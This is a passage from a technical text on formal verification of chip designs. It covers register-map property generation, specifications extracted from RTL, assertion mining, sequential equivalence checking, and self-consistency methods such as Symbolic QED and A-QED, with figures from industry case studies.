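The "no change" property covers far more cases than a typical test because the formal tool considers every address other than the register's own. If the circuit ignores bit 15 of the address, for example, a write to 0xF808 will also change `clk_sel1`. A simulation would catch this only if it wrote to that particular address and then checked `clk_sel1`, which has no obvious connection to the write.

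Engineers call these properties back-door checks because they refer to the flip-flops inside the block, whereas a front-door check uses only the bus. In Marvell's version of the front-door check, the tool writes a value, allows any activity except another write to the same address, and then reads the value back. Elaydi and Barandiaran call the period between the write and the read "gap activity". The tool also chooses the data, so one property covers every value that software could write.

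### Read-only and write-one-to-clear fields

If the access column contained RO (read-only) instead of RW, a write would have to leave the field unchanged. However, most read-only fields report what the hardware is doing, so their values change without a write from software. The "no change" property then needs another condition, such as `!hw_we`, where `hw_we` is the signal the hardware uses to update the field. Cypress' row has no column for this signal.

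OpenTitan's property generator leaves out fields that are difficult to check. Its template, from lowRISC (2019), the company that runs the project, generates assertions only for registers that the hardware cannot write. Within those registers, it covers only ordinary read-write fields with no write lock.

Write-one-to-clear (W1C) is a common policy for flags that report events. Accellera's *IP-XACT User Guide* (2023) gives the example of `RXFIFO_OVFL`, bit 1 of a status register, which reports that a receive buffer has overflowed. Software clears the flag by writing 1 to it, and writing 0 has no effect. A program can therefore clear one flag without disturbing the others in the same register. Accellera's *SystemRDL 2.0* (2018) defines the policy as `field = field & ~write_data`, which gives the property

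`wr && hit && !hw_we |=> ovfl == ($past(ovfl) & ~$past(wdata[1]))`

where `hit` now refers to the address of the status register.

The condition `!hw_we` excludes the hardest case, in which the buffer overflows again in the same cycle as software clears the flag. The policy's name doesn't determine whether hardware or software should take priority. In the logic that OpenTitan's *Register Tool* generates, software does, so a new event that lasts only one cycle would not be recorded. SystemRDL has a property for setting the priority, which SystemRDL Compiler's *SystemRDL Property Reference* lists as `precedence`.

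Some rules appear only in the map's descriptions. The flag next to `RXFIFO_OVFL` reports that the buffer contains data. Its machine-readable policy is "read-only", but according to its description, only reading the data register can clear it. An app that uses only the policy will not check this rule.

The rules that turn policies into properties can also be wrong. In *fix fpv csr assert*, the note on a fix to OpenTitan's generator, Google engineer Cindy Chen reports that most of the generated register assertions were unreachable because they compared the wrong form of the address. The W1C rule also failed to keep the old value when software wrote 0. Chen found the first fault in the project's nightly runs and the second when running the assertions on existing blocks.

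### Setting up a run

Besides the register map, the app needs information about how the block communicates. Cypress' block used AHB, a bus standard from ARM. In a control file, the engineers matched 17 of the app's standard signal names to the names in their design, with lines such as `haddr = mmio_haddr`. They also supplied a pattern that combined the names of the block, the register and the field to find each field's flip-flops. The pattern didn't work for the whole design because each register module followed a different naming convention.

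Burns and colleagues then had to describe how their bus differed from the standard. It could not delay a write, so they constrained its ready signal to stay active. Other constraints switched off the manufacturing test mode and prevented certain resets after the start of the run. The bus also had an extra security signal that the app didn't recognise, so the engineers edited the generated checker to hold the signal low. The resulting proofs don't cover operation with that signal high.

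Such edits aren't always possible. Infineon engineers Mohanty and Gadde used Cadence's app on a test chip, and their paper *Analogous Alignments* (2024) reports that the properties it generates are usually encrypted. The app also can't check project-specific register schemes. On a block whose map came from a concept engineer, the team still used it to find fields that software could write although the specification made them read-only. Counterexamples were usually no more than ten cycles long.

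Marvell's setup took half a day. The engineers supplied short sequences that define a read, a write and a reset. For the APB bus, another ARM standard, the read and write sequences came from a library. The reset sequence was specific to the design and held two reset signals active for 20 cycles.

Crutchfield, who co-wrote the Cypress study, later helped to automate this work. *Effortless, Methodical and Exhaustive Register Verification using what you already have* (Sridhar, Atha and Crutchfield, 2021) describes a program that creates the map, the bus description and the run commands from existing design data. The program produced the input files for a block with 64 registers in five seconds. The poster estimates that this would take 68 hours by hand, at four hours for each of 17 groups, but an engineer would probably get faster after the first few.

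### How long the proofs take

Cypress tried RegisterCheck on ten fields of its configurable logic block. The run took 108 minutes on one processor. Compiling the design took 32 minutes and proving the properties took 76, or 7.6 minutes per field. In its largest configuration, the block has 2,781 registers with 27,105 fields. Burns and colleagues calculated that checking all the fields at the same rate would take 205,998 minutes, or 143 days of processor time.

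They expected that well-chosen black boxes could make the proofs about 20 times faster, reducing the total to about seven days, but they had not tried this. Even then, the formal check would need more than three times as much processor time as simulation, which they estimated at a little over 50 hours for about 55,000 bus accesses. The argument for the app is that it saves engineers' time, since setting it up took a few days, while writing and debugging the simulation tests typically took four to six weeks.

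Besides the speed problem, RegisterCheck could not handle two modes that the block uses to shorten programming. Aliasing lets software reach a register through more than one address, and ganging lets it write to several registers at once. Both break the "no change" property by design, because a write to one address is supposed to change a register at another. Burns and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept and don't mention any bugs found in the ten fields.

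Other teams reported much shorter runs. Marvell checked blocks of 200 to 300 registers in two to three hours each, or roughly 36 seconds per register. It used a different tool and could spread the properties over several processors, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Marvell found many mismatches between design and specification, including wrong default values and fields with the wrong access policy. Sridhar and colleagues checked all 64 registers in 18 minutes, or five minutes when the jobs ran in parallel. They used the same Siemens app as Cypress but don't explain in their poster why their run was so much faster.

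### Infineon's register generator

Infineon's engineers applied formal checks to the company's in-house register generator, which reads a register map in XML and produces the RTL for the registers and their bus interface. The generator has 41 options, which control, for example, whether the registers run on a different clock from the bus. If every option were an on-off switch, there would be more than two trillion combinations.

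*Automated Formal Verification of a Highly-Configurable Register Generator* (Zhang, Olmos and Naik, 2024) presents a second program that reads the same XML file and options as the register generator and generates properties. The engineers tested independent options one at a time and options that affect each other in valid combinations, rather than trying to check every combination.

Besides the four properties above, two more apply to a register that software may write only in debug mode. One requires a write to succeed when the debug signal is high, and the other requires a bus error when it is low. Further properties cover writes by neighbouring hardware. The XML file also describes these writes, so the "no change" property can exclude them correctly.

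Adapting the existing simulation tests to one configuration took about 20 person-days. With the new framework, a configuration takes about three, including debugging, documentation and discussions with designers, but building the framework took about 80. For *n* configurations, the framework therefore takes 80 + 3*n* person-days, compared with 20*n* for simulation. After four configurations, the framework has still taken more time than simulation would have, at 92 person-days to 80, but after five it has taken less, at 95 to 100. The calculation excludes the time spent building the original simulation tests, which Infineon already had. A company starting with neither the tests nor the framework would probably save time sooner.

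The work also uncovered eleven new bugs in a generator that the team had already tested in simulation:

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---:|
| Safety flip-flops connected incorrectly | 3 |
| Error in the specification | 2 |
| Access protection or bus error missing | 2 |
| Generated RTL does not compile | 2 |
| Wrong reset value | 1 |
| Unsafe transfer between clocks | 1 |

A separate tool found the clock problem, and RTL that doesn't compile fails before any proof begins, so the generated properties found at most eight of the bugs. Three of these concern the safety flip-flops, storage elements that raise an alarm when they detect a fault. A register with a disconnected alarm still reads and writes normally, so Infineon had written separate properties for the alarm wiring. The more serious of the two access bugs stopped the circuit from reporting bus errors when its registers ran on several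 clocks.

Zhang and colleagues also achieved higher code coverage than with their old simulation tests, which did not exercise all the access policies. They point out that simulation could have matched this coverage with more work, but not within the project's schedule.

### One file for the design and its check

When one file supplies both the RTL and the properties, a passing check shows that they agree with the file and therefore with each other, but not that the file is right. Suppose `clk_sel1` should start at 1, but someone enters 0 in the map. The generator builds a field that resets to 0, the app generates a property that requires 0, and the proof succeeds. The documentation and the programmers' header files will contain the same mistake.

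This can easily happen in OpenTitan. *Register generator reggen and regtool* describes one script that produces the RTL with the option `-r` and the formal assertions with `-f`, both from the same file. If the file omits a readable field's reset value, the script assumes 0. The assertion template takes its expected value from the same place, so the omission causes no failure. A bug in the code that reads the file could go unnoticed in the same way.

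Generating everything from a single source makes the outputs more consistent, but their accuracy still depends on whoever wrote the source. The abstract of *SystemRDL 2.0* nevertheless states that this approach ensures "consistency and accuracy". Similarly, Zhang and colleagues consider unreliable specifications a solved problem because their design and verification teams now share one XML format. Two of their eleven bugs were errors in the specification, and the paper doesn't explain how these were found.

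An error in the map is easier to catch when it contradicts another entry. The slides for *Leveraging Formal to Verify SoC Register Map* show that Marvell's map listed two registers at the same address, the first with a reset value of 0x00 and the second with 0xFF. A write reached both registers, but a read returned only the first. Older tests that wrote a value and read it back always passed, because both registers held the same value by then. The app's reset check for the second register failed because it read 0x00 instead of 0xFF. No circuit could have satisfied both entries, and a script that searched the map for conflicting addresses could have found the error without a proof.

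As with generated wiring, the check can still catch generator bugs and later edits to the RTL. It can also test handwritten logic. OpenTitan allows a register's storage to sit outside the generated code, and its documentation warns that this external logic is not guaranteed to follow the policy in the map.

Companies may accept the loss of independence because it makes setup easier, as Cypress' experience shows. Burns and colleagues suggest generating the RTL from the same specification that RegisterCheck reads, so that the flip-flop names follow one pattern. This would remove one of their main setup problems, but the app could no longer catch an error in the specification that designers would have avoided when writing the RTL by hand. *Register Verification*, an article from Verification Academy, describes a different approach to unreliable maps, in which the register behaviour is inferred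 from the RTL and the designer reviews it.

### Correct registers in a faulty block

Even with a correct map, the properties cover only how registers store and return values. Judging by its name, the `clk_sel1` field selects a clock. If the designer has fixed the clock switch at clock 0, software can still write 2 to the field and read 2 back, and all four properties hold. A connectivity check could show whether the field reaches the switch, but only if someone adds that connection to a table.

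The overflow flag has the same problem in the other direction. A flag wired permanently to 0 has the right reset value, stays at 0 when software writes to it, and reads back correctly. A cover point that checks whether the flag can ever be 1 would expose this fault, but it would not expose a flag that goes high when the buffer is half full.

Bus checks, one level below the register checks, leave a similar gap. ZipCPU's *Formally verifying register handling* (2020), an article on a hardware design blog, describes a small register block that its author had proved free of bus protocol violations. The author then used a tool that makes small changes to a design and tests whether the checks detect them. Coverage was only 79%, because the proof did not check whether the bus returned the right values. Register properties fill that gap but would not detect a change to the logic that uses those values.

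For the overflow flag, the missing requirement could be written as

`full && push && !pop && !wr |=> ovfl`

using the signals of the eight-entry buffer from the discussion of unreachable code. The register map contains the flag's name, address, reset value and policy, but the only hint of this property is the phrase "overflow error" in the flag's description. An engineer who knows how the buffer works has to write it.

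## Extracting a specification from an existing design

Connectivity and register apps depend on a table that somebody has written. If that table is missing or untrusted, a tool can compute a specification from the RTL instead. This can save weeks of work, but it changes what a passing check means.

If a tool extracts a specification S from a design D, and every statement in S is true of D, then D satisfies S by construction. A check of D against S will pass whether or not D has bugs, so a pass doesn't show whether D is correct. At most, it tests the extraction software. Kühne, Große and Drechsler make the same point in *Property Analysis and Design Understanding* about a tool that generates properties from a circuit. The properties hold by construction, so the user still has to compare them with the specification.

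S can reveal a bug only when it is compared with information that did not come from D. A person who knows what the design should do can read S and look for mistakes, or a program can compare S with a table that someone wrote independently. A team can also check later versions of the design against S, which shows where the behaviour has changed but not whether the change was right.

### A swapped wire

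Take a chip whose sensor block raises two alarms, one for temperature and one for supply voltage. According to the software manual, temperature should trigger interrupt 4 and voltage interrupt 5, but the designer has swapped the two wires. An extraction tool follows the wires in the RTL and writes this table:

```
src,dest
sensor.temp_alarm,cpu.irq[5]
sensor.volt_alarm,cpu.irq[4]
```

A connectivity app turns the rows into two assertions and proves both.

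A reviewer who compares the table with the manual will catch the swap immediately, but one who only looks for something odd will probably miss it, because each alarm reaches an interrupt input and each input has exactly one driver. If the sensor's supplier had called the outputs `alarm[0]` and `alarm[1]`, the reviewer would need the supplier's documentation as well as the manual.

If the reviewer misses the swap, the team will use the table to check later versions of the chip, and the checks will pass as long as the wires stay swapped. If a designer corrects the mistake, both rows will fail, and a colleague who trusts the table may swap the wires back. Had the original wiring been correct, the same procedure would have been useful, since an accidental swap in a later version would make both rows fail.

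### Connection tables

Vendors call the extraction of connection tables "reverse connectivity." Cadence offers it for derivative designs, which reuse much of an existing chip. If the earlier chip works, that is evidence from outside the RTL that the extracted table is right.

The chipmaker Synaptics used the method without a trusted design to start from. In *SoC Verification of Analog IP Integration through Automated, Formal-Based, Rule-driven Spec Generation*, Palaniswamy, Kalyanaraman and colleagues describe a chip with 200 million gates and about 25 analog blocks. The documentation of the blocks' connections was poor, or out of date because nobody had recorded late changes. Engineers used to trace every port by hand through waveforms or code, which took 12 to 14 hours for a block with 100 ports.

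With the new method, engineers write rules that specify where a Mentor Graphics tool starts, which direction it goes, how it passes through logic and flip-flops, and where it stops. For example, the tool works back from an input of an analog block to the first flip-flop or chip pin that drives it. It also records ports tied to a constant. The engineers briefly review the resulting table, share it with the designers and correct obvious errors. They then rerun the extraction and use the new table as the "golden" baseline for the connectivity app.

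This cut the work from 120–160 hours to three or four. Palaniswamy and colleagues don't report how many bugs it found, and the time saved suggests that the review was light. At 100 ports per block, 25 blocks have about 2,500 ports, so even engineers who spent all four hours reading the table would have had less than six seconds per port. That may be enough time to notice an unconnected port, but it is hardly enough to look up each connection in a supplier's manual.

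Palaniswamy and colleagues accept that the baseline may contain errors, but argue that repeated checks during the project will expose them. This is wrong, because the checks can expose an error like the swapped wire only if someone changes that connection for another reason and investigates the failure.

Comparing an extracted table with an independently written one is more informative. It can find errors that an ordinary connectivity check misses, because extraction also lists connections missing from the written table, such as Marvell's forgotten clock signal. Do and colleagues limit extraction to single segments of a failing path, because extracting the whole path takes much longer and requires the user to state its depth in advance.

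### Register policies

*Register Verification* describes how engineers at Samsung and Mentor Graphics extracted the access policies of registers. Their method needs the address and location of each register, but no information about how the register should behave.

For each bit, a formal tool determines what a read or a write can do. There are two operations, two possible data values, two values that the bit can hold beforehand and two that it can hold afterwards, which makes sixteen cases. The engineers write `W1_01` for a write of 1 that changes the bit from 0 to 1. For an ordinary read-write bit, only six cases can occur:

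`R0_00, R1_11, W0_00, W0_10, W1_01, W1_11`

A small program condenses these to `Rx_xx + Wy_xy`, which means that a read returns the stored value without changing it, and a write replaces it with the new data. Further properties determine the reset value and which events can change the bit, bringing the total to 30 per bit. The engineers call them exploration properties. Both a proof and a failure help describe the bit, so a failed exploration property is not an error.

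The sixteen cases can describe behaviour that no standard policy covers. For example, one bit accepted new data only under certain conditions. When the engineers used properties based on the standard policies, the result was "read-only", although software could sometimes change the bit. The sixteen cases described it correctly.

They can also show behavior that a policy's name doesn't specify. For a write-one-to-clear interrupt flag, the tool found that the flag can still be 1 after software writes 1 to it, because in that design a new interrupt arriving at the same moment takes priority over the clear. A designer still has to confirm that this is the right priority.

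The engineers applied the method to three industrial designs that Samsung had already manufactured and compared the results with the written specifications. The documents described 145 of 992 register bits (14.6%) incorrectly. Some errors were small, such as a field listed with seven bits instead of eight. In more serious cases, the documents listed a register as read-only or read-write when its behaviour was more complicated.

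This comparison was informative because people had written the documents separately, but a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the document or the design is wrong. The engineers counted all 145 mismatches as errors in the documents and reported no design bugs. That is plausible for finished chips, but correcting a document is also much cheaper than correcting a finished chip.

To shorten the designers' review, the program can list each distinct behaviour only once. This makes unusual registers easy to find but hides some mistakes. If a bit that should be read-only is accidentally an ordinary read-write bit, it behaves like hundreds of others, so designers reading the short list have no reason to check it.

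### Properties mined from simulations

Assertion miners look for patterns in recorded simulations. An early example is GoldMine, from the University of Illinois. Sheridan, Liu and Vasudevan explain in *GoldMine* that the tool typically simulates a design for 10,000 cycles with random inputs. For each output, it then searches for input combinations that always led to the same value, considering only inputs that can affect that output. A formal tool tries to prove that each pattern holds for the RTL. If the proof fails, GoldMine adds the counterexample to its data and looks for a more precise pattern.

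The formal proof removes coincidences, but it can't remove bugs. Consider again the circuit that should acknowledge a request after two cycles but takes three. In every simulation, `ack` goes high three cycles after `req`, so a miner could propose

`req |-> ##3 ack`

and the formal tool would prove it. The team would then have a proved assertion that requires the bug.

Sheridan and colleagues acknowledge that the assertions pass trivially on the design they came from and may not reveal departures from the specification. They recommend using them to check later versions, for example after an engineer has rewritten an arithmetic unit to make it faster. They also asked the designers of Rigel, a processor with more than 1,000 cores, to rank a sample of assertions. The designers would have written about 65% of the sample themselves, considered 18% trivial, and found another 18% so complex that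 they would not have written them. The scale had no grade for an assertion that was true of the design but contrary to its purpose.

Li, Rangarajan and colleagues' *Marrying Simulation and Formal Made Easier!* describes how Samsung's processor team in Austin ran a commercial miner, Synopsys' BugScope, on passing simulations and then checked the properties it produced with Jasper. In one example, the miner inferred that a counter never exceeds 27.

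BugScope's properties are true of the simulated runs but not necessarily of the design, so they can fail even on the version they came from. A failure means that the formal tool reached behaviour that the simulations did not. Either the tests missed a legal case, or the formal set-up lacked a constraint and allowed an illegal one. A failure can also reveal a design bug, but in the first-generation design none did:

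| Unit | Proved | Undecided | Missing test | Wrong or missing constraint | Design bug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 193 | 237 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 205 | 531 | 17 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 165 | 375 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Samsung had already manufactured this design and tested it thoroughly, so few bugs can have remained. The 102 failures still helped improve the tests and constraints. One showed that the formal set-up was sending two commands with the same identification number, which the real chip never does. On the next design, whose simulations were less mature, a single unit produced 301 failures. The engineers investigated only 37 of them and again found no design bugs.

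Li and colleagues call the proved properties "golden assertions" and reuse them in later simulations. The name is too strong, because a proved property can still be wrong. If the proof shows that the counter cannot exceed 27 but the limit should have been 24, the assertion keeps the wrong limit. Somebody has to read the properties to find such errors, and miners can produce a great many properties. *Automatic Assertion Mining in Assertion-Based Verification* (Heidari Iman, Di Natale and Morin-Allory, 2026), a survey of these tools, reports that one miner, HARM, generates far more assertions than its competitors without necessarily covering more of the design's behaviour.

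Kühne and colleagues make the reading easier by handling one outcome at a time. The user states the outcome, and the tool computes conditions that guarantee it. For a circuit whose output is `a && (b || c)`, the tool can report that the output is 1 if `a` and `b` are 1, or if `a` and `c` are 1. A designer who wanted the output to be 1 only when `a` and `b` are both 1 will notice the extra case.

Language models can preserve bugs in the same way when they write assertions from RTL. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (Mali and Karfa, 2026) tested this with a 4-bit adder. Each stage should produce a carry when at least two of its three inputs are 1, but a misplaced operator made it carry only when both of the bits being added were 1. A model wrote 14 assertions from the faulty code, and Jasper could prove only five of them on the correct adder. *DeepAssert* (2025) tries to avoid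 the problem by having the model infer each module's specification from the original document and the relationships between modules, rather than from the details of the code.

### Using the old design as the specification

In sequential equivalence checking, the old design serves as the specification for the new one. Feng, Chen and Li, in *Sequential Equivalence Check beyond Clock Gating Verification*, call two designs equivalent if they start from valid initial states and, given the same inputs, produce the same outputs in every clock cycle. The two designs may have different flip-flops. Simpler checkers, which teams use to compare RTL with the gates synthesized from it, generally need the flip-flops to match one to one, so they struggle when an engineer moves logic across a flip-flop.

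Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues, in *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations*, describe how IBM's tool works:

1. Join the inputs of the two designs, as in the search for unknown values, and put each design into its initial state, usually the state after reset.
2. Connect each pair of corresponding outputs to an exclusive-OR gate, which produces 1 when they differ. The property to prove is that it never does.
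3. Add constraints that exclude illegal inputs, and specify when a difference between outputs doesn't matter.
4. Look for signals inside the two designs that seem to be equal. Assume that they are, simplify the combined circuit accordingly, and try to prove the assumptions. Drop any that fail and repeat until all the remaining ones hold.
5. For each output, report a proof, a waveform that shows a mismatch, or the number of cycles within which no mismatch can occur.

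The fourth step makes the method practical. The combined circuit is twice the size of one design, but its two halves are usually mostly the same, and the tool can merge the parts it proves equal. IBM could check designs with tens of thousands of storage elements this way.

The old design is a complete specification of the behaviour being compared, because it determines every output in every cycle. A circuit with `ack` wired permanently to 1 satisfies the property `req |-> ##2 ack`, but it fails a comparison with a working circuit. But the old design also contains details that nobody requires. For example, a data output may hold any value while its `valid` signal is low, yet a change to that value causes a mismatch. An engineer who knows the convention has to limit the comparison to cycles when `valid` is high.

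### Clock gating at NVIDIA

Clock gating, which stops the clock of idle flip-flops to save power, suits this method well because it usually shouldn't affect the results. *A Formal Verification App Towards Efficient, Chip-Wide Clock Gating Verification*, by Chatterjee, Fields and Suhaib, describes how NVIDIA compares two copies of the same RTL, one with clock gating off and one in which the tool can turn it on or off. An app connects the two copies' inputs and generates an assertion for each output.

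In a typical bug, the clock should run whenever `vld_1`, `vld_2` or `vld_3` is high, but the designer forgot `vld_3`. If only `vld_3` is high, the clock stays off and the circuit loses the data. The copy without clock gating keeps the data, so comparing the two circuits reveals the bug without a description of what the circuit should do with the data.

On one graphics processor, simulation and equivalence checking each found 16 bugs related to clock gating. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, it would have taken another nine person-months of simulation to find the eight hardest bugs that equivalence checking found. On a mobile processor, equivalence checking found more than 40 bugs, over half of them after many months of simulation.

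Many of the proofs were incomplete. In three of the four graphics units for which NVIDIA gives figures, the tool fully proved fewer than 10% of the assertions. In one of these units, for some outputs, it could rule out a mismatch only in the first six cycles. That unit has 15 pipeline stages, so six cycles may not be enough for an input to affect the final output.

Constraints are another risk. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that an overly strong assumption can make a wrong output in one copy match a wrong output in the other, so they add constraints only to remove mismatches that are not real bugs.

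### What an equivalence proof carries over

If the old design meets a requirement on its outputs, a full proof of equivalence shows that the new design meets it too, under the same constraints and from the same initial states. IBM's engineers can therefore skip long test runs after a successful check. Intel used the same reasoning for arithmetic operations in its graphics processors. According to KiranKumar and colleagues, proving every operation from scratch took three to five days on ten machines, while comparing each new version with an already proven one took less than an hour on one machine.

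A proof of equivalence shows that the new version behaves like the old one, including any bugs. It was strong evidence of correctness at Intel because the team had already proved the old version correct by another method. If the old version has only passed some simulations, any bugs they missed will also be in the new one.

Equivalence also doesn't show that a change achieved its purpose, since returning the original code unchanged would pass the check. In Chang, Kim and Shin's *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), a language model rewrites RTL to save power. The system first checks that each new version is equivalent to the original. It then measures power, and accepts the version only if it uses less and stays within limits on area and timing. Across five designs, this reduced power by an average of 23.6%.

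Most equivalence checkers also require the two designs to match cycle by cycle, as Li, Zhao and colleagues note in *SE3*. A user can account for a fixed delay, such as one extra pipeline stage, but a redesign that takes a varying number of cycles needs a more general method.

If a team changes the behaviour on purpose, the old design can serve as the specification only for the parts that should stay the same. When Intel's engineers add an instruction to a processor, they constrain the inputs to exclude it and check that all the old instructions work as before. When they replace fixed numbers in a design with adjustable parameters, they can compare the two versions only at the original values. When they add a feature that software can disable through a control bit, they compare the old design with the new one while the feature is off. Siemens recommends a similar comparison for designs with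 added protective logic. None of these checks tests the new instruction, setting or feature itself. An engineer has to specify its correct behaviour because the old design doesn't define it.

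## Testing a design for self-consistency and progress

Some requirements apply to almost every design of a given kind, so a tool can generate properties from them without a full specification or the older version of the design that equivalence checking needs. For example, a multiplication should give the same result whatever ran before it, and every request should eventually get an answer. These properties check more of a design's function than rules about array indices or dead code, but an engineer has to describe the design's operations or interfaces.

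### Running every instruction twice

Self-consistency checking compares a design with itself at two different moments. Researchers at Stanford developed a version for processors called Symbolic QED, short for "quick error detection". It grew out of a method for testing manufactured chips by running each instruction twice. Singh, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection*, describe the formal version, which works as follows on a processor with 32 registers:

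1. Reserve registers 0 to 15 for original instructions and registers 16 to 31 for duplicates, so that register 0 is paired with 16, 1 with 17, and so on. Divide the memory in the same way.
2. Start from a state in which both halves hold the same values. A short simulation can produce one.
3. Let the formal tool choose any sequence of valid instructions that uses only the first half.
4. Run the sequence again on the second half, so that `ADD r12, r4, r8` becomes `ADD r28, r20, r24`.
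5. When both runs have finished, check that every pair of registers matches.

The property is the same for every processor with these registers:

`qed_ready |-> (r0 == r16) && (r1 == r17) && … && (r15 == r31)`

The signal `qed_ready` goes high when both runs are complete. A small module generates this signal and creates the duplicates. Engineers write this module once for each instruction set and attach it to the design only during verification.

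Lonsing, Mitra and Barrett (2020), in *A Theoretical Framework for Symbolic Quick Error Detection*, describe a bug that the method found in an open-source RISC-V processor. When two multiplications ran in consecutive clock cycles, the second one produced a wrong result. One instruction and its duplicate are enough to expose such a bug:

```
MUL r15, r12, r12
MUL r31, r28, r28
```

If `r12` and `r28` both hold 5, the first multiplication stores 25 in `r15`. The second follows immediately and stores a different value in `r31`, so the property fails. If the original sequence is an addition followed by a multiplication, the test passes, because the duplicate addition separates the two multiplications. The tool tries every sequence up to its depth limit, so nobody has to guess which one triggers the bug.

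A mismatch always means that the processor has a bug. An instruction should compute its result only from its inputs and change only its output register. If every instruction in the test behaves this way, the duplicates receive the same values as the originals and produce the same results. Lonsing and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on what any instruction is supposed to compute.

Singh and colleagues tested Symbolic QED on OpenSPARC T2, an open-source chip with eight processor cores and 500 million transistors. They inserted 92 bugs modelled on difficult faults in commercial chips, and the method found all of them. The full chip was too large for the formal tool, so they ran nine reduced versions in parallel, the smallest with a single core.

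| Location of bug | Shortest run (min) | Average run (min) | Longest run (min) | Instructions needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Processor core | 22 | 46 | 90 | 3 |
| Caches and other shared parts | 78 | 164 | 188 | 3–4 |
| Power management | 205 | 266 | 333 | 5 |

All of these bugs appear within a few instructions of the starting state, so the experiment provides little evidence about bugs that take many instructions to trigger. Ganesan and Nuthakki (2019), in *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification*, addressed those bugs by letting the tool choose the starting state as well. They generated random bugs that took about 100,000 instructions to trigger in ordinary test programs, and detected 97.9% of them. Runs took up to 5 minutes on a simple RISC-V core and up to 2.5 hours on a more complex one. They also found several previously unknown bugs in open-source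 designs.

### From processors to accelerators

An accelerator is a circuit built for a particular kind of task, such as encryption or image processing. Processors have a detailed public instruction set, but accelerators often lack a precise specification, according to *Formal Verification Framework for Hardware Accelerator Designs*, a paper from Intel by Bhensdadiya, Patel and Jain. A check that needs no specification is therefore more attractive for accelerators.

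*A-QED Verification of Hardware Accelerators* (Singh, Lonsing and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea without needing to split the registers. The formal tool sends the accelerator a sequence of inputs, repeats one of them later, and checks that the output is the same both times.

In one example, four buffers take turns sending inputs to processing units. A clock-enable signal should pause the whole circuit, but the designer forgot to connect it to the fourth buffer. If the pause comes during that buffer's turn, the buffer releases its input while the processing unit is off, and the input is lost. The next input takes its place and produces the wrong output. The same input gives the right output without a pause, so the check fails.

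The team compared A-QED with simulation on a memory controller of about 97,600 gates. A-QED found every bug that simulation had found in the configurations studied, plus some that simulation had missed. Setting up A-QED took one person-day, compared with 30 for simulation, and its average counterexample was 6 cycles long, compared with 224 for simulation. The study left out three configurations in which earlier inputs are supposed to affect later results, because A-QED would report those effects as errors.

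Size also limited A-QED. It ran for 12 hours without finishing on NVIDIA's deep-learning accelerator, which has about 16 million gates. *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition* (Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a method that splits accelerators into smaller parts and checks each part for consistency. In tests on 109 faulty versions of various accelerators, some with around 200 million gates, the method found all the bugs that simulation had found. On the very large designs, it found each bug in less than 30 minutes. The method can raise false alarms because an inconsistent part doesn't always make the whole accelerator wrong, but none occurred in the experiments.

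### When earlier operations should matter

G-QED (Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues, 2023) handles accelerators whose results depend on earlier operations. Suppose one operation sets a scale factor and another computes a scaled result. Repeating the second operation after changing the factor should give a different answer, so the tool must compare only runs with the same factor. An engineer lists the registers that are allowed to influence each result.

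The value of such a register may still be changing while earlier operations finish, which makes it hard to know when to read it. G-QED avoids this problem with three copies of the design:

- The first copy receives a sequence of inputs and finishes processing them. The tool then records the listed registers.
- The second copy receives the same sequence, but two further operations follow without waiting for it to finish.
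- The third copy finishes a sequence that leaves the same values in the listed registers, and then receives the same two operations.

The second and third copies must give the same output for these two operations. In one example, a buffer has room for 15 entries but signals that it is full one entry too late. The sixteenth entry overwrites the one before it. The overwrite happens in the busy second copy but not in the third, so their outputs differ.

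Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested G-QED on 44 designs, including two AI accelerators that had already passed industrial verification. In these two, it found all the bugs found earlier and nine new ones. Four of the nine came from inaccuracies in the specification and five from the RTL. The work took 21 person-days, compared with 370 for the industrial verification. The comparison favours G-QED because the 370 days also included testing what the accelerators compute, which a consistency check doesn't cover. The accelerators were also fairly small, at about 71,000 gates each. In the slides *Quick & Thorough Verification of Processors and Hardware Accelerators*, the Stanford group describes G-QED as thorough for designs of up to half a million gates and leaves larger ones to future work.

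### Operations that are always wrong

Self-consistency can't detect an operation that is wrong in the same way every time. If a processor's multiplier always gives a result one too high, 5 × 5 is 26 in both `r15` and `r31`, so the property still holds.

Singh and colleagues close this gap for A-QED with a *single-action check*, which tests each operation once, starting from reset, against a specification of its result. Together, this check and consistency establish that every result is correct, provided that the accelerator always responds in time and can always return to its reset state. The single-action check guarantees the correct result for any input that arrives directly after reset. The accelerator can then return to reset, go through any history of inputs and receive the original input again. Consistency requires the second result to match the first, so the result is correct after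 any history.

This division of labour greatly reduces how much a person has to specify, because they must define what each operation computes but not how it should behave in every possible combination with others. However, the guarantee requires full proofs of both parts, and these tools search only to a limited depth.

For processors, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SEPE-SQED*, replace the duplicate instruction with a different program that should give the same result. For example, three subtractions can perform the addition `ADD rd, rs1, rs2`:

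```
SUB t1, rs1, rs1
SUB t2, t1, rs2
SUB rd, rs1, t2
```

The first line produces 0, the second produces −`rs2`, and the third subtracts that from `rs1`, which gives `rs1` + `rs2`. If addition is always one too high but subtraction works, the two results differ and the check fails. Software searches for these equivalent programs and gives priority to ones that avoid the instruction under test. The search requires a formula for what each instruction computes, such as *O* = *I₁* + *I₂* for addition. The method therefore does use a specification, but one that applies to every processor with the same instruction set.

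### Every request gets one answer

A design that stops responding never produces a second result to compare, so these methods check progress separately. A-QED requires each output to arrive within a number of cycles that the designer sets. Symbolic QED can check that a processor core keeps completing instructions, but on OpenSPARC T2 the tool could check this for at most 17 instructions.

AutoSVA, a program from Princeton, generates progress properties for individual modules. Orenes-Vera, Manocha and colleagues (2021), in *AutoSVA*, start from the observation that many modules communicate through requests and responses. The designer describes each such pair in comments next to the module's list of inputs and outputs. With simplified signal names, the description of a unit that loads data from memory looks like this:

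```
load: req -in> res
req_val = start_i && is_load_i
req_ack = free_o
[3:0] req_transid = tag_i
res_val = done_o
[3:0] res_transid = tag_o
```

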